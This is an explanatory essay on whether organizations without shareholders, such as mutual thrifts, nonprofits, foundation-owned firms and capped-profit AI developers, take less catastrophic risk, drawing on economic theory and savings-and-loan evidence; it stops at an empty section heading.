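# Does removing owners' equity change how organizations take on catastrophic risks?

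## What does it mean to remove owners' equity?

Owners' equity is what is left for an organization's owners after it has paid every other claim. Most large businesses are stock companies, whose shareholders hold that equity and can sell it. But many organizations have no shareholders, including customer-owned banks and insurers and nonprofit hospitals and universities. Some well-known European companies, such as Carlsberg and Rolex, are controlled by foundations. Economists have long argued over whether such organizations take fewer risks than stock companies. American researchers took up the question in earnest after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when many mortgage lenders failed, both with and without shareholders. The question now also applies to developers of advanced AI, some of which have given control to people with no claim on the profits.

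"Removing equity" can mean several things, because a share of stock combines a claim on profit, control rights, exposure to loss, and a contribution to the capital that absorbs losses. Law or contract can remove one of these and leave the rest in place.

### The four parts of equity

Most people mean the claim on profit when they talk about ownership. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) describes an organization as a set of contracts in which most parties are promised a payment, such as wages, interest, or the amount on a supplier's invoice. Because income is uncertain and these payments are fixed, somebody has to take the difference, whether it is positive or negative. Whoever does so holds the residual claim.

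Control rights are the power to choose directors and to make or block major decisions. Fama and Jensen divide any decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and checking the result. In a large company, managers propose and carry out decisions, while a board approves and checks them and can fire the managers. Shareholders vote on only a few matters, such as who sits on the board and whether to merge. So even in an ordinary stock company, the people who decide are mostly not the people who bear the result, and Fama and Jensen group such companies with mutuals and nonprofits for that reason. Stock companies differ from the other two because they face outside pressure. Their shares have a public price, and a dissatisfied buyer can acquire enough of them to replace the board.

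Limited liability caps what shareholders can lose, and others bear any loss beyond that. Suppose a company has assets of $100 million and debts of $90 million, which leaves its shareholders $10 million. If it loses $4 million, the shareholders bear all of it. If it loses $30 million, they lose their $10 million and the creditors lose the other $20 million. If instead an accident at its plant does $500 million of damage to the neighbours, the company owes $590 million and has only $100 million to pay it. The shareholders still lose $10 million, and the creditors and neighbours are left unpaid by $490 million between them.

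For creditors, the same $10 million is the capital cushion. A stock company can increase it by selling new shares. A mutual, which is a bank or insurer owned by its depositors or policyholders, traditionally could increase it only by keeping its earnings. Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025), in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, note that mutual thrifts (thrifts are American lenders that concentrate on home mortgages) tend to hold more capital for this reason.

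Removing shareholders therefore doesn't remove the capital that absorbs losses, and it doesn't protect the neighbours in the example any better. A mutual with $10 million of retained earnings has the same amount to lose as a stock company with $10 million of shareholders' money, and the same limited amount to compensate the neighbours. Removing shareholders does change who gains when a gamble pays off and who has the power to take it.

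### The forms

| Form | Claim on profit | Control rights | Exposure to loss | Source of the cushion | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock company | Shareholders | Shareholders, through an elected board | Shareholders, up to their investment | Share sales and retained profit | Nothing |
| Mutual | Customers, who cannot trade the claim | Customers on paper, often managers or trustees in practice | Customers, through the shared surplus | Mostly retained earnings | Tradable shares, and most outside capital |
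| Cooperative | Members, who may be workers, customers or producers | Members, usually one vote each | Members, up to what they put in | Members' contributions and retained surplus | Outside shareholders |
| Nonprofit | Nobody | A board with no claim on the surplus | No owner; the mission suffers | Gifts, endowment and retained surplus | Claim on profit, and owners who can lose money |
| Foundation-owned firm | The foundation, for its stated purpose, and any minority shareholders | The foundation's board | The foundation and any minority shareholders | Retained profit, sometimes share sales | A personal claim on profit for those in control |
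| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders | Shareholders, through a board with a wider duty | Shareholders, up to their investment | Share sales and retained profit | Nothing; only the directors' duty differs |
| Capped-profit company | Investors and staff up to a ceiling, then a nonprofit | The nonprofit | Investors, up to their investment | Investors' money | The top of the investors' claim, and their control |

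Mutuals vary more than their entries suggest. Policyholders and depositors can withdraw their money at a price fixed by a rule, and Fama and Jensen regard each withdrawal as a small liquidation that takes assets out of the managers' hands. But few customers use their votes. Balla and colleagues report that depositors typically ignore elections or sign their votes over to management. Some mutual savings banks never gave depositors a vote. Philanthropists founded them in the 19th century to give working people a safe place to save, and the trustees chose their own successors. These banks came close to zero-equity control, meaning control by people who hold no claim on the profits, because the trustees had the power while the claim on earnings belonged to the depositors. A 1987 American law also allowed hybrids, in which a mutual thrift sets up a holding company and sells a minority stake to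 outside investors. By 2006, 67 of the thrifts in the sample had done so.

A nonprofit may earn a large surplus, but it may not pay that surplus out to the people who control it. In *The Role of Nonprofit Endowments*, Fisman and Hubbard (2003) take this rule, known as the non-distribution constraint, as the defining feature of nonprofits. They write that shareholders are the residual bearers of risk in a business. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its reserves and endowment have to bear that risk instead.

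Like other companies, a foundation-owned firm has shares and profits, and it is often listed on a stock exchange. But its controlling shareholder is a foundation that nobody owns. *Foundations can do more than philanthropy* (2026), by Philea, the European foundations' association, calls such a foundation "an asset-owning institution without owners". The foundation receives dividends, but its board members cannot keep them for themselves. Family foundations are a partial exception, since they typically pay profits to the founder's relatives.

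A company can still pursue profit when no person has a claim on that profit. In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Ørberg distinguish companies that a nonprofit holds for income from companies it holds to steer what they do. They put Novo Nordisk, Rolex and Ikea in the first group and argue that these companies maximize the value of their cash flows much as their competitors do. The clothing company Patagonia mixes the two. One nonprofit receives its profits and spends them on environmental causes, while a separate trust holds the votes and oversees how the clothes are made. Tax law explains that split and also why nonprofits rarely control companies in the United States, where a private foundation that keeps more than 20% of a business faces a tax of up to 200% on the excess.

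The public benefit corporation is in the table mostly as a contrast, because it removes no part of equity. Shareholders keep the profits and the votes, but the directors' duties change. Under the Delaware Code, they must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider other groups only where doing so serves the shareholders' financial interests. In July 2026 a Delaware court held that directors of a public benefit corporation need not maximize shareholder value when they approve a change of control. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026)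 describes the ruling as the first on the point. But the statute gives outsiders no right to hold directors to the stated benefit, and it protects any informed, disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, created the newest form, the capped-profit company, in 2019. Investors and employees could earn up to a ceiling, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. For the first investors the ceiling was 100 times their money, so it limited only the most extreme gains. Someone who put in $10 million could take out $1 billion. In October 2025 the company replaced this arrangement with a public benefit corporation in which, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit keeps control and holds conventional equity.

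### Two kinds of risk

An organization can fail, or it can hurt people who have nothing to do with it. Two nuclear accidents show how far apart these can be. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, observe that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 could cost the public less than it cost the company that owned the reactor. The owner arranged $412 million of credit to buy replacement power and faced a cleanup bill of about $1 billion, and for years state regulators refused to let it earn a return on the plant. That is risk to the organization itself. At Chernobyl in 1986 the damage lay overwhelmingly outside the fence, which is harm to outsiders. (Chernobyl also had no shareholders. The Soviet state owned it.)

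Reactor owners have their own reason to prevent an accident like Three Mile Island, but American law gave them much less reason to worry about one like Chernobyl. In 1987, the law relieved them of responsibility for damage to the public above roughly $660 million. Private insurance covered the first $160 million, and a levy on all reactor operators covered the rest up to that limit. The owner of the wrecked reactor paid at most $5 million toward the levy, the same as every other operator. Congress has since raised these amounts.

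The two risks can also move in opposite directions, depending on whose risk one measures. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a 1998 US Supreme Court decision that made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up the toxic sites of an insolvent subsidiary. Parents became safer, and those with the most at stake gained about 1% in market value around the court's hearing of the case. Their subsidiaries' plants then released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than comparable plants did. Output did not rise, but the plants had cut back on cleaner production methods by 15% to 17%. Within the subsidiaries, though, the two risks rose together, since the subsidiaries also became more likely to carry a high-risk credit score.

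### How researchers compare the forms

The simplest method is to take organizations of different forms at one date and compare how they fared afterward. Of the roughly 1,160 thrifts that Balla and colleagues examined, 743 were mutuals in 2006. Over the next seven years, which covered the housing bust and its aftermath, 2.3% of the mutuals and 11.5% of the stock thrifts failed.

Ownership is only one possible explanation for a gap that wide, because organizations are not assigned their form at random. A cautious founder may choose a cautious form, in which case the good record is due to the founder's temperament rather than the form. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, concede that a founder's decision to hand a company to a foundation is "clearly non-random" and depends on things like purpose and culture that are hard to measure. They match each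 foundation-owned firm with others of similar size in the same industry, which accounts for size and industry but does little to account for temperament. Selection also affects which organizations keep their form. Many mutual thrifts had sold shares and become stock companies in the decades before 2006, so the ones still in the sample were those that had not wanted to convert or had not managed to.

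Statistical controls can also remove too much. Balla and colleagues compare thrifts with similar finances in similar local economies and find that mutuals still failed less often than stock thrifts. Their controls include the share of lending that went to construction and land development, the only kind of loan concentration that predicted failure. But stock thrifts had moved into those loans faster during the boom. If they did so because of their ownership, holding the loans constant removes part of ownership's effect, and Balla and colleagues warn that their estimate may be too low.

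A conversion study controls for the founder's temperament by following the same organizations before and after they change their form of ownership. The usual design compares the change at organizations that switched with the change over the same years at those that did not, which removes any trend common to both. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used this design on American nuclear plants, about half of which passed from price-regulated utilities to companies selling power at market prices. Safety did not deteriorate after the sales, and probably improved. But several things tend to change at once in a conversion. The plants got new owners and new prices together, and most had shareholders both before and after, so the result bears on how owners earn their money and only indirectly on whether there are owners at all. The timing of a conversion can also distort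 the comparison, because a mutual that sells shares usually wants the money for something, often growth, and a lender set on growing might have taken more risk under any form of ownership. There are few conversions to study among foundation-owned firms, which rarely change hands.

The cleanest evidence comes from changes in law that affect some organizations and not others, such as the Supreme Court ruling. Before it, some regional courts held parent companies broadly responsible for their subsidiaries' pollution and others did not, so the ruling changed the rules in some regions and barely changed them in others. Akey and Appel could therefore compare plants in the two sets of regions that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. No company had chosen its region with the ruling in mind. Such a change also tends to alter one part of equity at a time. The ruling reduced owners' exposure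 to loss without changing their claim on profit or their control, which makes it easier to say what caused the extra pollution. But this kind of evidence is narrow, since no law has ever turned a random half of an industry into nonprofits. And where a law merely offers a choice, as the 1987 act did for mutual thrifts, selection is again a problem because managers decide whether to take it up.

### Stand-ins for disaster

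All of these designs depend on counting events, and catastrophes are too rare for that. Dubin and Rothwell cite an official estimate of 0.03% for the chance of a core meltdown at one reactor in one year. At that rate, the expected number of meltdowns among 50 reactors over 20 years is 0.3. If we compared two groups of that size with different forms of ownership, and one form were twice as safe as the other, the expected numbers would be 0.3 and 0.15, and the most likely outcome in both groups would be no meltdowns.

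So researchers count more common outcomes that they hope go along with disaster, such as bank failures, regulatory violations, toxic releases and patient deaths. Hausman used unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation doses. She says that the risk of catastrophe can't be measured directly and that she presumes her measures are linked to it. Even the data on these measures are sparse enough to make results fragile. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated this kind of analysis after correcting problems in the data and method, and found a much smaller and less significant effect of the plant sales on emergency shutdowns.

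Stand-ins are also less informative about harm to outsiders. An emergency shutdown costs a power plant's owner a lot of revenue, and Hausman suspects that this is why plants selling at market prices did well on her measures. But an owner who works to prevent shutdowns may still spend too little on preventing an accident whose cost would fall mainly on other people. Hausman thinks that limited liability leaves the private incentive to prevent such an accident too weak without a strict regulator. Similarly, bank failures directly measure risk to the bank itself, but they are a poor guide to what an organization will do when outsiders would bear the losses.

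## Why would removing equity change how much risk an organization takes?

Economists who expect organizations without shareholders to be more careful usually start with the conflict between a company's shareholders and its lenders. Shareholders keep everything the company is worth beyond its debts, but limited liability caps their losses. So a gamble can benefit them while leaving everyone else worse off overall. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) compare such an owner to someone playing poker with borrowed money who can lose only a small stake. They argue that this is why nobody lends $100 million to a business whose owner has put in $10,000.

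### Gambling with other people's money

Suppose the same company as before, with assets of $100 million, debts of $90 million and $10 million left for its shareholders, puts everything into a venture that will be worth either $130 million or $60 million, with equal chances. The venture is a bad one because it is worth only $95 million on average. But the shareholders will have $40 million left after paying the debt if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so the average value of their stake doubles to $20 million. The average amount the creditors can expect falls from $90 million to $75 million. Of the $15 million they lose, $10 million goes to the shareholders and $5 million is the venture's expected loss. Economists call it risk shifting when shareholders gain from a risky venture at their creditors' expense.

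Jensen and Meckling treat shares as an option to buy the company back from its creditors by repaying its debt. Shareholders will use this option only if the company turns out to be worth more than the debt. Wider swings in the company's value make the option more valuable, because shareholders keep any value above the debt and can leave the company to its creditors if it is worth less.

Ordinary creditors can protect themselves. A lender who foresees the venture will pay only $75 million for the promise of $90 million, so the shareholders bear the cost of the gamble. Lenders also write limits on dividends and further borrowing into their contracts. Jensen and Meckling doubt that such terms can ever protect lenders completely, since they would have to cover almost every operating decision and the lenders would end up running the company. The finance scholars Eugene Fama and Merton Miller wrote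 in 1972 that conflicts between shareholders and lenders were probably unimportant in practice. Jensen and Meckling replied that only evidence could settle the matter.

Bank depositors have much less reason to protect themselves, because governments insure their deposits. Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, showed that this insurance is also an option, in effect giving the bank the right to sell its assets to the insurer for the amount it owes its depositors. If the company above is a bank and its $90 million of debt consists of insured deposits, the guarantee costs the insurer nothing while the bank holds safe assets, and $15 million on average once the bank takes the gamble. If the insurer charges the same premium in both cases, it underprices the riskier bank's insurance and gives that bank a $15 million subsidy. *Bank Capital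 Adequacy, Deposit Insurance and Security Values, Part I* (1978) shows more generally that making a bank's assets riskier without changing their value makes its shares worth more and increases what the insurer may have to pay. The subsidy also encourages banks to grow. In *How Do Government Guarantees Affect Deposit Supply*, which builds on Merton's model, banks that become riskier take in more insured deposits because their fees stay low.

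A mutual has the same insurance and could make the same bet, but nobody would own the $40 million stake if the bet paid off. Its managers hold no shares, and they lose their future pay if the mutual fails. Balla and colleagues therefore expect them to take less risk than the managers of a stock thrift, who may be paid partly in shares or options and may lose control to a buyer if they neglect the share price.

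The difference should depend on how much the shareholders have to lose. If the bank owed its depositors $50 million instead of $90 million, it could repay them even if the venture failed. The shareholders would then bear the whole average loss of $5 million, so they would turn the venture down. Balla and colleagues make the same point about a bank with a valuable business that it would lose if it failed.

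### Harm larger than the organization's assets

The neighbours of a chemical plant have less protection than any lender, because they never agreed to a price or a contract. They can sue after an accident, but they can collect no more than the company has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this limit affects decisions made before an accident. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

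Shavell's model makes the second problem precise. Let *x* be the amount spent on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *L* the harm an accident does. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)L*, and at that level one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. But a risk-neutral organization that has assets *y*, smaller than *L*, and is liable for every accident it causes will minimize *x + p(x)y*. If the harm is 100 times its assets, it stops spending on care when one more dollar would still prevent $100 of expected harm. If its assets are small enough, it takes no care at all.

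The law can encourage more care by holding an organization liable only when it has been negligent. An organization that takes proper care then avoids liability entirely, which can be enough of an incentive even when it could not pay for the full harm. This rule still fails for organizations with very little to lose.

Voluntary insurance does not solve the problem either. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of coverage, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that no court could have collected from them. So the people least able to pay for an accident also have the least reason to insure. Compulsory insurance makes them pay for the expected harm through the premium, and it leads them to take proper care if the insurer can see how careful they are. If the insurer can't, they may take less care than they would have with their own assets at risk. The alternative is to require a minimum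 level of assets, but Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this may keep some parties with few assets out of activities they ought to be allowed to pursue.

This argument doesn't depend on who owns the organization, so a nonprofit utility with $100 million has the same reason to ignore damage above that amount as a stock company with $100 million. Akey and Appel found that plants released more toxic waste once their parent companies were better shielded from liability. That fits Shavell's theory, but it concerns how much owners stand to lose, and a nonprofit has no owners whom a court could make pay. A nonprofit does differ in what its directors can gain, because they can't keep the profit from building the plant or the money saved by neglecting it.

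### Quality that buyers cannot see

A similar argument applies to customers. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed in 1980 that nonprofits do well where buyers can't easily judge what they are getting, because the non-distribution constraint reduces what managers gain from cheating. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned this idea into a simple model. An entrepreneur collects the price first and then chooses the quality, which no court can verify. Cutting quality saves money but also hurts the entrepreneur in other ways, which may include a damaged reputation or a bad conscience.

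The owner of a for-profit business keeps every dollar saved. The founder of a nonprofit has to spend the savings inside the organization, on perks such as better offices, free meals or shorter working days, and values a dollar of these perks at only *d* dollars, where *d* is less than 1. If lowering quality by one unit has a personal cost of *b* dollars for each of them, the owner improves quality until the next unit would cost *b*, while the founder continues until it would cost *b/d*. If a dollar of perks is worth 50 cents, the founder will pay up to twice as much as the owner for the last improvement.

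Glaeser and Shleifer point to evidence that for-profit nursing homes gave patients more sedatives than nonprofit ones did, since sedation is a cheap way to keep them calm. They note that Hansmann applied the same idea to mutual savings and loans, which began when middle-class savers ran a real risk that someone would misuse or take their money.

The result depends on *b* being greater than zero. If the founder doesn't care about quality and has no reputation to lose, *b* and *b/d* are both zero, and the nonprofit cuts quality as far as the for-profit does. The non-distribution constraint only strengthens the founder's existing reasons to maintain quality. The benefit also lasts only as long as the constraint does. A founder who could collect the money first and convert to a for-profit company later would not have made a binding commitment. The larger the potential profits, the more a founder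 gives up by accepting the constraint, so very profitable businesses are unlikely to be nonprofits.

In the model, the market rewards organizations for being trustworthy to customers but not to outsiders. Parents will pay more for a nursery they trust, so even a selfish founder may choose the nonprofit form. People who live next to a factory don't buy its products, so they don't pay extra for safety. The model therefore gives a reason to expect nonprofits to treat customers better, but much less reason to expect the same for outsiders.

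*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and that comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating is the wrong test. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) notes that university rankings now give applicants plenty of information, while dental practices, whose patients have little, are mostly for-profit. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, trace some of the success of nonprofit businesses to their stability instead. If they are right, nonprofit status could still reduce risk to the organization itself, but for reasons that have little to do with honesty toward buyers.

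### Managers without owners

Shareholders also monitor managers, and organizations without shareholders lose that oversight. Fama and Jensen point out that a nonprofit has no shares to buy, so outsiders cannot remove its managers through a takeover.

Nonprofits make up for some of this with their boards. Fama and Jensen observe that the members are often donors who serve without pay, and that few if any managers have a vote. Universities also appoint presidents and deans for fixed terms, so someone has to review their work when the term ends. The boards of mutual banks and insurers, however, seldom replace managers and mainly guard against fraud and theft. Fama and Jensen cite two savings and loans whose annual meetings attracted a total of four depositors in more than a decade.

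Weak oversight can make an organization either more or less risky. A manager who answers to nobody may avoid difficult decisions and run a safe, inefficient business. In the 1960s, when few lenders failed, this was the main worry about mutuals. Balla and colleagues note that researchers then wrote about excessive pay, self-dealing and waste, and turned to risk shifting only after the savings and loan crisis. But the same freedom allows a manager to pursue growth for its own sake, and a lender that expands quickly into a business it doesn't understand takes a large risk even if nobody there intends to. When a mutual loses value, it has no share price to fall and no shareholders to lose money. Depositors could withdraw their money, but insured depositors have little reason to monitor the lender.

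Researchers disagree about what such managers want. Horwitz (2005) surveys theories about nonprofit hospitals in *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?* In some, managers pursue size and quality because nobody judges them by profit. In others, nonprofits attract unusually altruistic people, or physicians take control and run the hospital for their own benefit. Glaeser (2002) argues in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms* that nonprofits often come to resemble workers' cooperatives, and he sees signs that elite staff have captured hospitals, museums, universities and the church. He still thinks nonprofits perform their basic missions reasonably well, probably because they have to compete in outside markets.

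Several of these motives can replace the profit that the non-distribution constraint takes away. A director who wants the organization to be the largest or most admired in its field stands to gain from a gamble. The mission can have the same effect, since someone who believes that a new product will save lives may be in more of a hurry than any shareholder.

Organizations without shareholders may also find it harder to recover from a loss, because they usually can't sell new shares to rebuild their capital. The comparison is less clear for nonprofit hospitals, which Horwitz notes have access to donations and tax-exempt debt. Where capital is hard to replace, an organization that hasn't built up extra in advance is closer to failure than a stock company that made the same mistake.

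### A worked example

Suppose a company with $100 million in assets can rush a product to market. The launch will earn $20 million, which the company will pay out before anything can go wrong, but it also adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of harm to outsiders. On average, society loses $100 million to gain $20 million, so the company should not launch.

The company's shareholders will launch anyway, because an accident can cost them only the 100 that it owns. On average, they lose 1 and gain 20.

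Suppose that a manager, rather than the shareholders, decides whether to launch. The manager has no share in the gain and has a job worth 5, which would be lost if an accident destroyed the company. The 1% chance of an accident makes the manager's expected loss from launching 0.05, so the manager declines. But if waiting brings a 10% chance that the organization loses its funding, perhaps because a rival has launched first, the expected loss from waiting is 0.5. That is ten times the expected loss from launching, so the manager launches.

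| Who decides | Gain from launching | Average loss from launching | Average loss from waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 20 | 100 | 0 | Wait |
| Shareholders | 20 | 1 | 0 | Launch |
| Manager with no share in the gain | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | Wait |
| The same manager, with funding at risk | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Launch |

The harm of 10,000 doesn't affect the manager's decision, which would be the same if the accident did 1,000 or 10 million of harm, as long as it still destroyed the company. The manager's potential loss is a twentieth of the shareholders', and the manager waits in the first case only because launching offers no personal gain. Any personal benefit from launching worth more than 0.05, such as a bit of prestige, would lead the manager to launch.

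Paying the manager more does not make them more cautious once funding is at risk, because they would lose the same job after an accident or a loss of funding. The manager launches whenever the chance of losing the funding is higher than the chance of an accident, which here is 1%.

Removing equity removes the upside, but it does not make anyone bear the harm to outsiders. Other measures can do that under any form of ownership. If shareholders had 2,000 at stake, they would lose 20 on average and would no longer gain from launching. If the law required them to insure against the full harm, a fair premium would be 100, five times what the launch earns. A regulator could also forbid the launch.

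Finally, the controller may give the harm some weight. After the company pays out its 100, an accident leaves victims with 9,900 in uncompensated losses, which is an expected loss of 99. Shareholders gain 19 by launching, so they would wait only if they valued each dollar lost by strangers at 19 cents or more. The manager with funding at risk gains only 0.45 and would wait if they valued each of those dollars at half a cent. Removing the upside therefore allows a much smaller concern for others to change the decision, as in Glaeser and Shleifer's model. If the controller has no such concern, removing the upside makes no difference once waiting becomes costly.

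Concern for outsiders doesn't guarantee caution either, because the product might also benefit them. A controller who counted strangers' losses in full would still launch if they believed the product's benefits to the public were worth more than 100. People devoted to a mission may overestimate what it will achieve.

### What the evidence should show

If risk shifting is important, stock lenders should take more risk than mutuals, and the gap should be widest among lenders with little capital. A mutual that converts to a stock company should also become riskier. If mutuals are safer simply because cautious people prefer to run them, conversion should change risk much less. Weak monitoring leads to a different pattern, in which lenders without shareholders rarely fail, but some fail badly after a manager pursues growth for years and nobody intervenes.

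Foundation-owned firms should fall in between. The people who control them can't keep the profits, but many of these firms have minority shareholders and a share price, so they still face some outside scrutiny.

The theory of hidden quality implies that nonprofit hospitals should do better mainly on the parts of care that patients and insurers can't easily check. Their advantage should shrink where the people in charge care less about quality, and it may shrink when money is short.

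There is no reason to expect that removing shareholders would, by itself, make much difference to the risk of harm to outsiders. A power plant without shareholders should be about as dangerous to its neighbours as a similar plant with shareholders, if both face the same regulator and have the same assets at stake. It should be safer if the people who control it answer to the neighbours or care about them. Caution that comes only from having no shareholders to profit from risk should disappear when delay threatens the organization's funding, while caution that comes from concern for outsiders should last longer.

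## Do mutual lenders and insurers take less risk than stock ones?

American thrifts are a good place to test these predictions. Mutual and stock thrifts take the same kind of insured deposits, make mostly home loans and have the same supervisors. Balla and colleagues note that they differ only in how they are governed and how easily they can raise outside money. Hundreds of thrifts have switched from mutual to stock ownership, so researchers can study conversions, and enough thrifts have failed for them to study failures too.

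Those failures mainly measure risk to the organization itself, but they also hurt outsiders, because the deposit insurer has to cover the losses and may run out of money. The FDIC's *History of the Eighties* cites an official estimate of $160.1 billion for the cost of the savings and loan crisis, part of which taxpayers paid. Taxpayers lose money only when a thrift fails, which is also when its managers lose their jobs, so a mutual manager who is careful in order to keep their job protects taxpayers too. The neighbours of a chemical plant don't have this protection, because the plant can harm them for years without its operator going out of business.

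### Conversions in the 1980s

For decades, savings and loans took short-term deposits and made mortgages at fixed rates. When interest rates rose sharply in the early 1980s, they had to pay depositors more than their loans earned, and many failed between 1981 and 1983. The government responded by letting them lend to businesses and developers, invest directly in real estate and hold less capital. Sharma's *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard* links these new powers to a second, larger wave of failures between 1985 and 1992.

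Regulators also encouraged mutuals to sell shares because the industry needed capital and the deposit insurer could not afford to close every insolvent thrift. Schrand and Unal (1998), in *Hedging and Coordinated Risk Management*, report that stock companies held 30% of the industry's assets at the end of 1982 and 74% six years later. Crofton, Dopico and Wilcox count 3,856 mutual thrifts in 1974 and 979 in 1995.

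In *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, Esty (1997) compared stock and mutual thrifts from 1982 to 1988. Profits varied more at stock thrifts, which is consistent with their taking more risk. Thrifts that converted from mutual to stock then put more of their money into risky assets, and their profits became more variable. Esty argues that a mutual's depositors hold both the fixed claim and the residual claim, so they have less to gain from a gamble that favours one claim at the expense of the other.

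Cordell, Mac Donald and Wohar (1993) compared stock, mutual and converted savings and loans (thrifts) from 1981 to 1989, using measures such as the share of assets in real estate. According to Balla and colleagues, the study found that stock thrifts were riskier than mutuals, as were thrifts that had converted before 1980, when managers faced fewer restrictions after a conversion. This suggests that the effect of selling shares depends on what the rules let the new owners do.

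*A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (Esty, 1997) follows one stock thrift and one mutual, similar before 1983, from 1983 to 1988. The stock thrift adopted a riskier strategy only after it converted to stock ownership. The strategy eventually led to its failure, but by then the thrift had made large payments to its controlling shareholders. A single pair can't show how common this was, but it does show that owners could profit from a thrift that later failed.

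Owners could also profit at the deposit insurer's expense without gambling, by paying themselves dividends. Suppose a thrift owes depositors $100 million and its assets are really worth $95 million, but lenient accounting rules let it value them at $103 million. If it pays shareholders a $2 million dividend, the insurer's loss rises from $5 million to $7 million. The economists George Akerlof and Paul Romer described this practice in 1993 and called it looting. Balla and colleagues report that Randall Kroszner and Philip Strahan found insolvent and nearly insolvent thrifts paying dividends in this period when they could have kept the money. A mutual has no shareholders to pay, though its managers could still overpay themselves.

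Kroszner and Strahan (1996), in *Regulatory Incentives and the Thrift Crisis*, argue that regulators attracted nearly $10 billion of private capital into the industry by letting weak mutuals convert to stock ownership and pay dividends before they had rebuilt their capital. The dividends were in effect part of the price of that capital. So the losses came from the combination of share ownership and a regulator short of cash, and they might have been much smaller under a regulator that could afford to close insolvent thrifts.

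Conversion did not increase every kind of risk. Schrand and Unal studied 81 thrifts with assets above $500 million that converted between 1984 and 1988, comparing them with 36 established stock thrifts and 123 mutuals. They separated interest-rate risk, which had caused the first wave of failures, from credit risk, the risk that borrowers don't repay. They measured interest-rate risk as the mismatch between assets and debts whose rates would reset within a year. In a 1995 draft of the study, the converting thrifts' mismatch was initially larger than that of stock thrifts by about 7% of assets, but nine quarters after conversion the difference was below 1%. When the researchers included derivatives, which thrifts can use to offset changes in interest rates, the difference disappeared after about five quarters.

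Credit risk rose more slowly. The draft measures it by the real estate that thrifts held as an investment, a small part of their assets. The converting thrifts began with less of this real estate than stock thrifts and closed about 15% of the gap in nine quarters. Those that had sold their shares at relatively high prices, and so had more room to grow, closed about half of it within two years. The draft does not add the two risks together because they are measured in different units. The version that Schrand and Unal published in 1998 concludes that total risk rose.

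These results complicate the idea that mutuals were safer. Mutuals were more exposed to the risk that had ruined much of the industry a few years earlier. Federal agencies had long required savings and loans to specialize in fixed-rate mortgages, so managers had not sought out this risk. But mutuals were slower to reduce it than thrifts that had just sold shares. Having no shareholders may make managers less likely to take new risks, but it may not give them much reason to reduce existing ones.

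### Did conversion cause the risk?

Katerina Simons, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, studied New England's thrifts in 1992, after a property boom there collapsed. Of the region's 468 thrifts in 1983, 128 later converted from mutual to stock ownership, more than half of them in 1986 and 1987. By the time of the study, 4% of the mutuals and 11% of the stock thrifts had failed. Among savings banks with more than $100 million in assets, those that converted in 1986 and 1987 lost 2.1% of their loans in 1990, while mutuals lost 0.8%.

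Simons also found that the converting banks already had more of their money in business loans, construction loans and commercial property than the mutuals did from 1983 to 1985, before they converted. The difference grew after conversion. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, since managers who liked risk were more likely to convert, and conversion let them take more of it.

Managers also had a reason to convert because a mutual's accumulated surplus has no founding shareholders to claim it, so it goes to whoever buys the new shares. In Simons's example, a mutual has a surplus worth $5 for each share it plans to sell. If it sells the shares at $10, buyers own part of a bank worth $15 a share on paper. Depositors had the first right to buy, but fewer than 5% of them usually did, while managers and directors bought about 20% of the shares. Of the New England thrifts that converted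 in 1986, the 55 still trading in March 1987 had seen their shares rise by an average of 62%.

A year later, that average gain had shrunk to 7% and half of the remaining thrifts traded below their conversion price. But few managers had sold. Among the thrifts whose share price fell after conversion, insiders increased their holdings at 14 and reduced them at five. Simons concludes that they were overconfident, like other investors in the region, and not deceitful. This fits poorly with the theory of risk shifting, in which owners knowingly gamble with someone else's money. New shareholders who expect a good return can push a bank into making bad loans even when everyone involved believes the loans are good.

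Later conversions look different. Jahera, Page and Hudson (2006), in *Financial Condition and Performance of Savings and Loans*, tracked the finances of 154 thrifts that converted in 1992 and 1993, for up to three years before and after conversion. They compared the changes with those at other thrifts and concluded that conversion alone had not significantly changed strategy or performance. Holdings of low-rated bonds rose from the second year, but they also rose at established stock thrifts.

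The study is not a strong test. It did not measure construction lending, which caused much of the damage in other periods, and its data ended before any downturn could expose bad loans. But conditions for thrifts were also different. The industry had stabilized, and the thrifts converting then already had capital averaging about 7.5% of assets, when the legal minimum was between 1.5% and 3%. Failing thrifts could also no longer expect a rescue.

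### When somebody else pays for the losses

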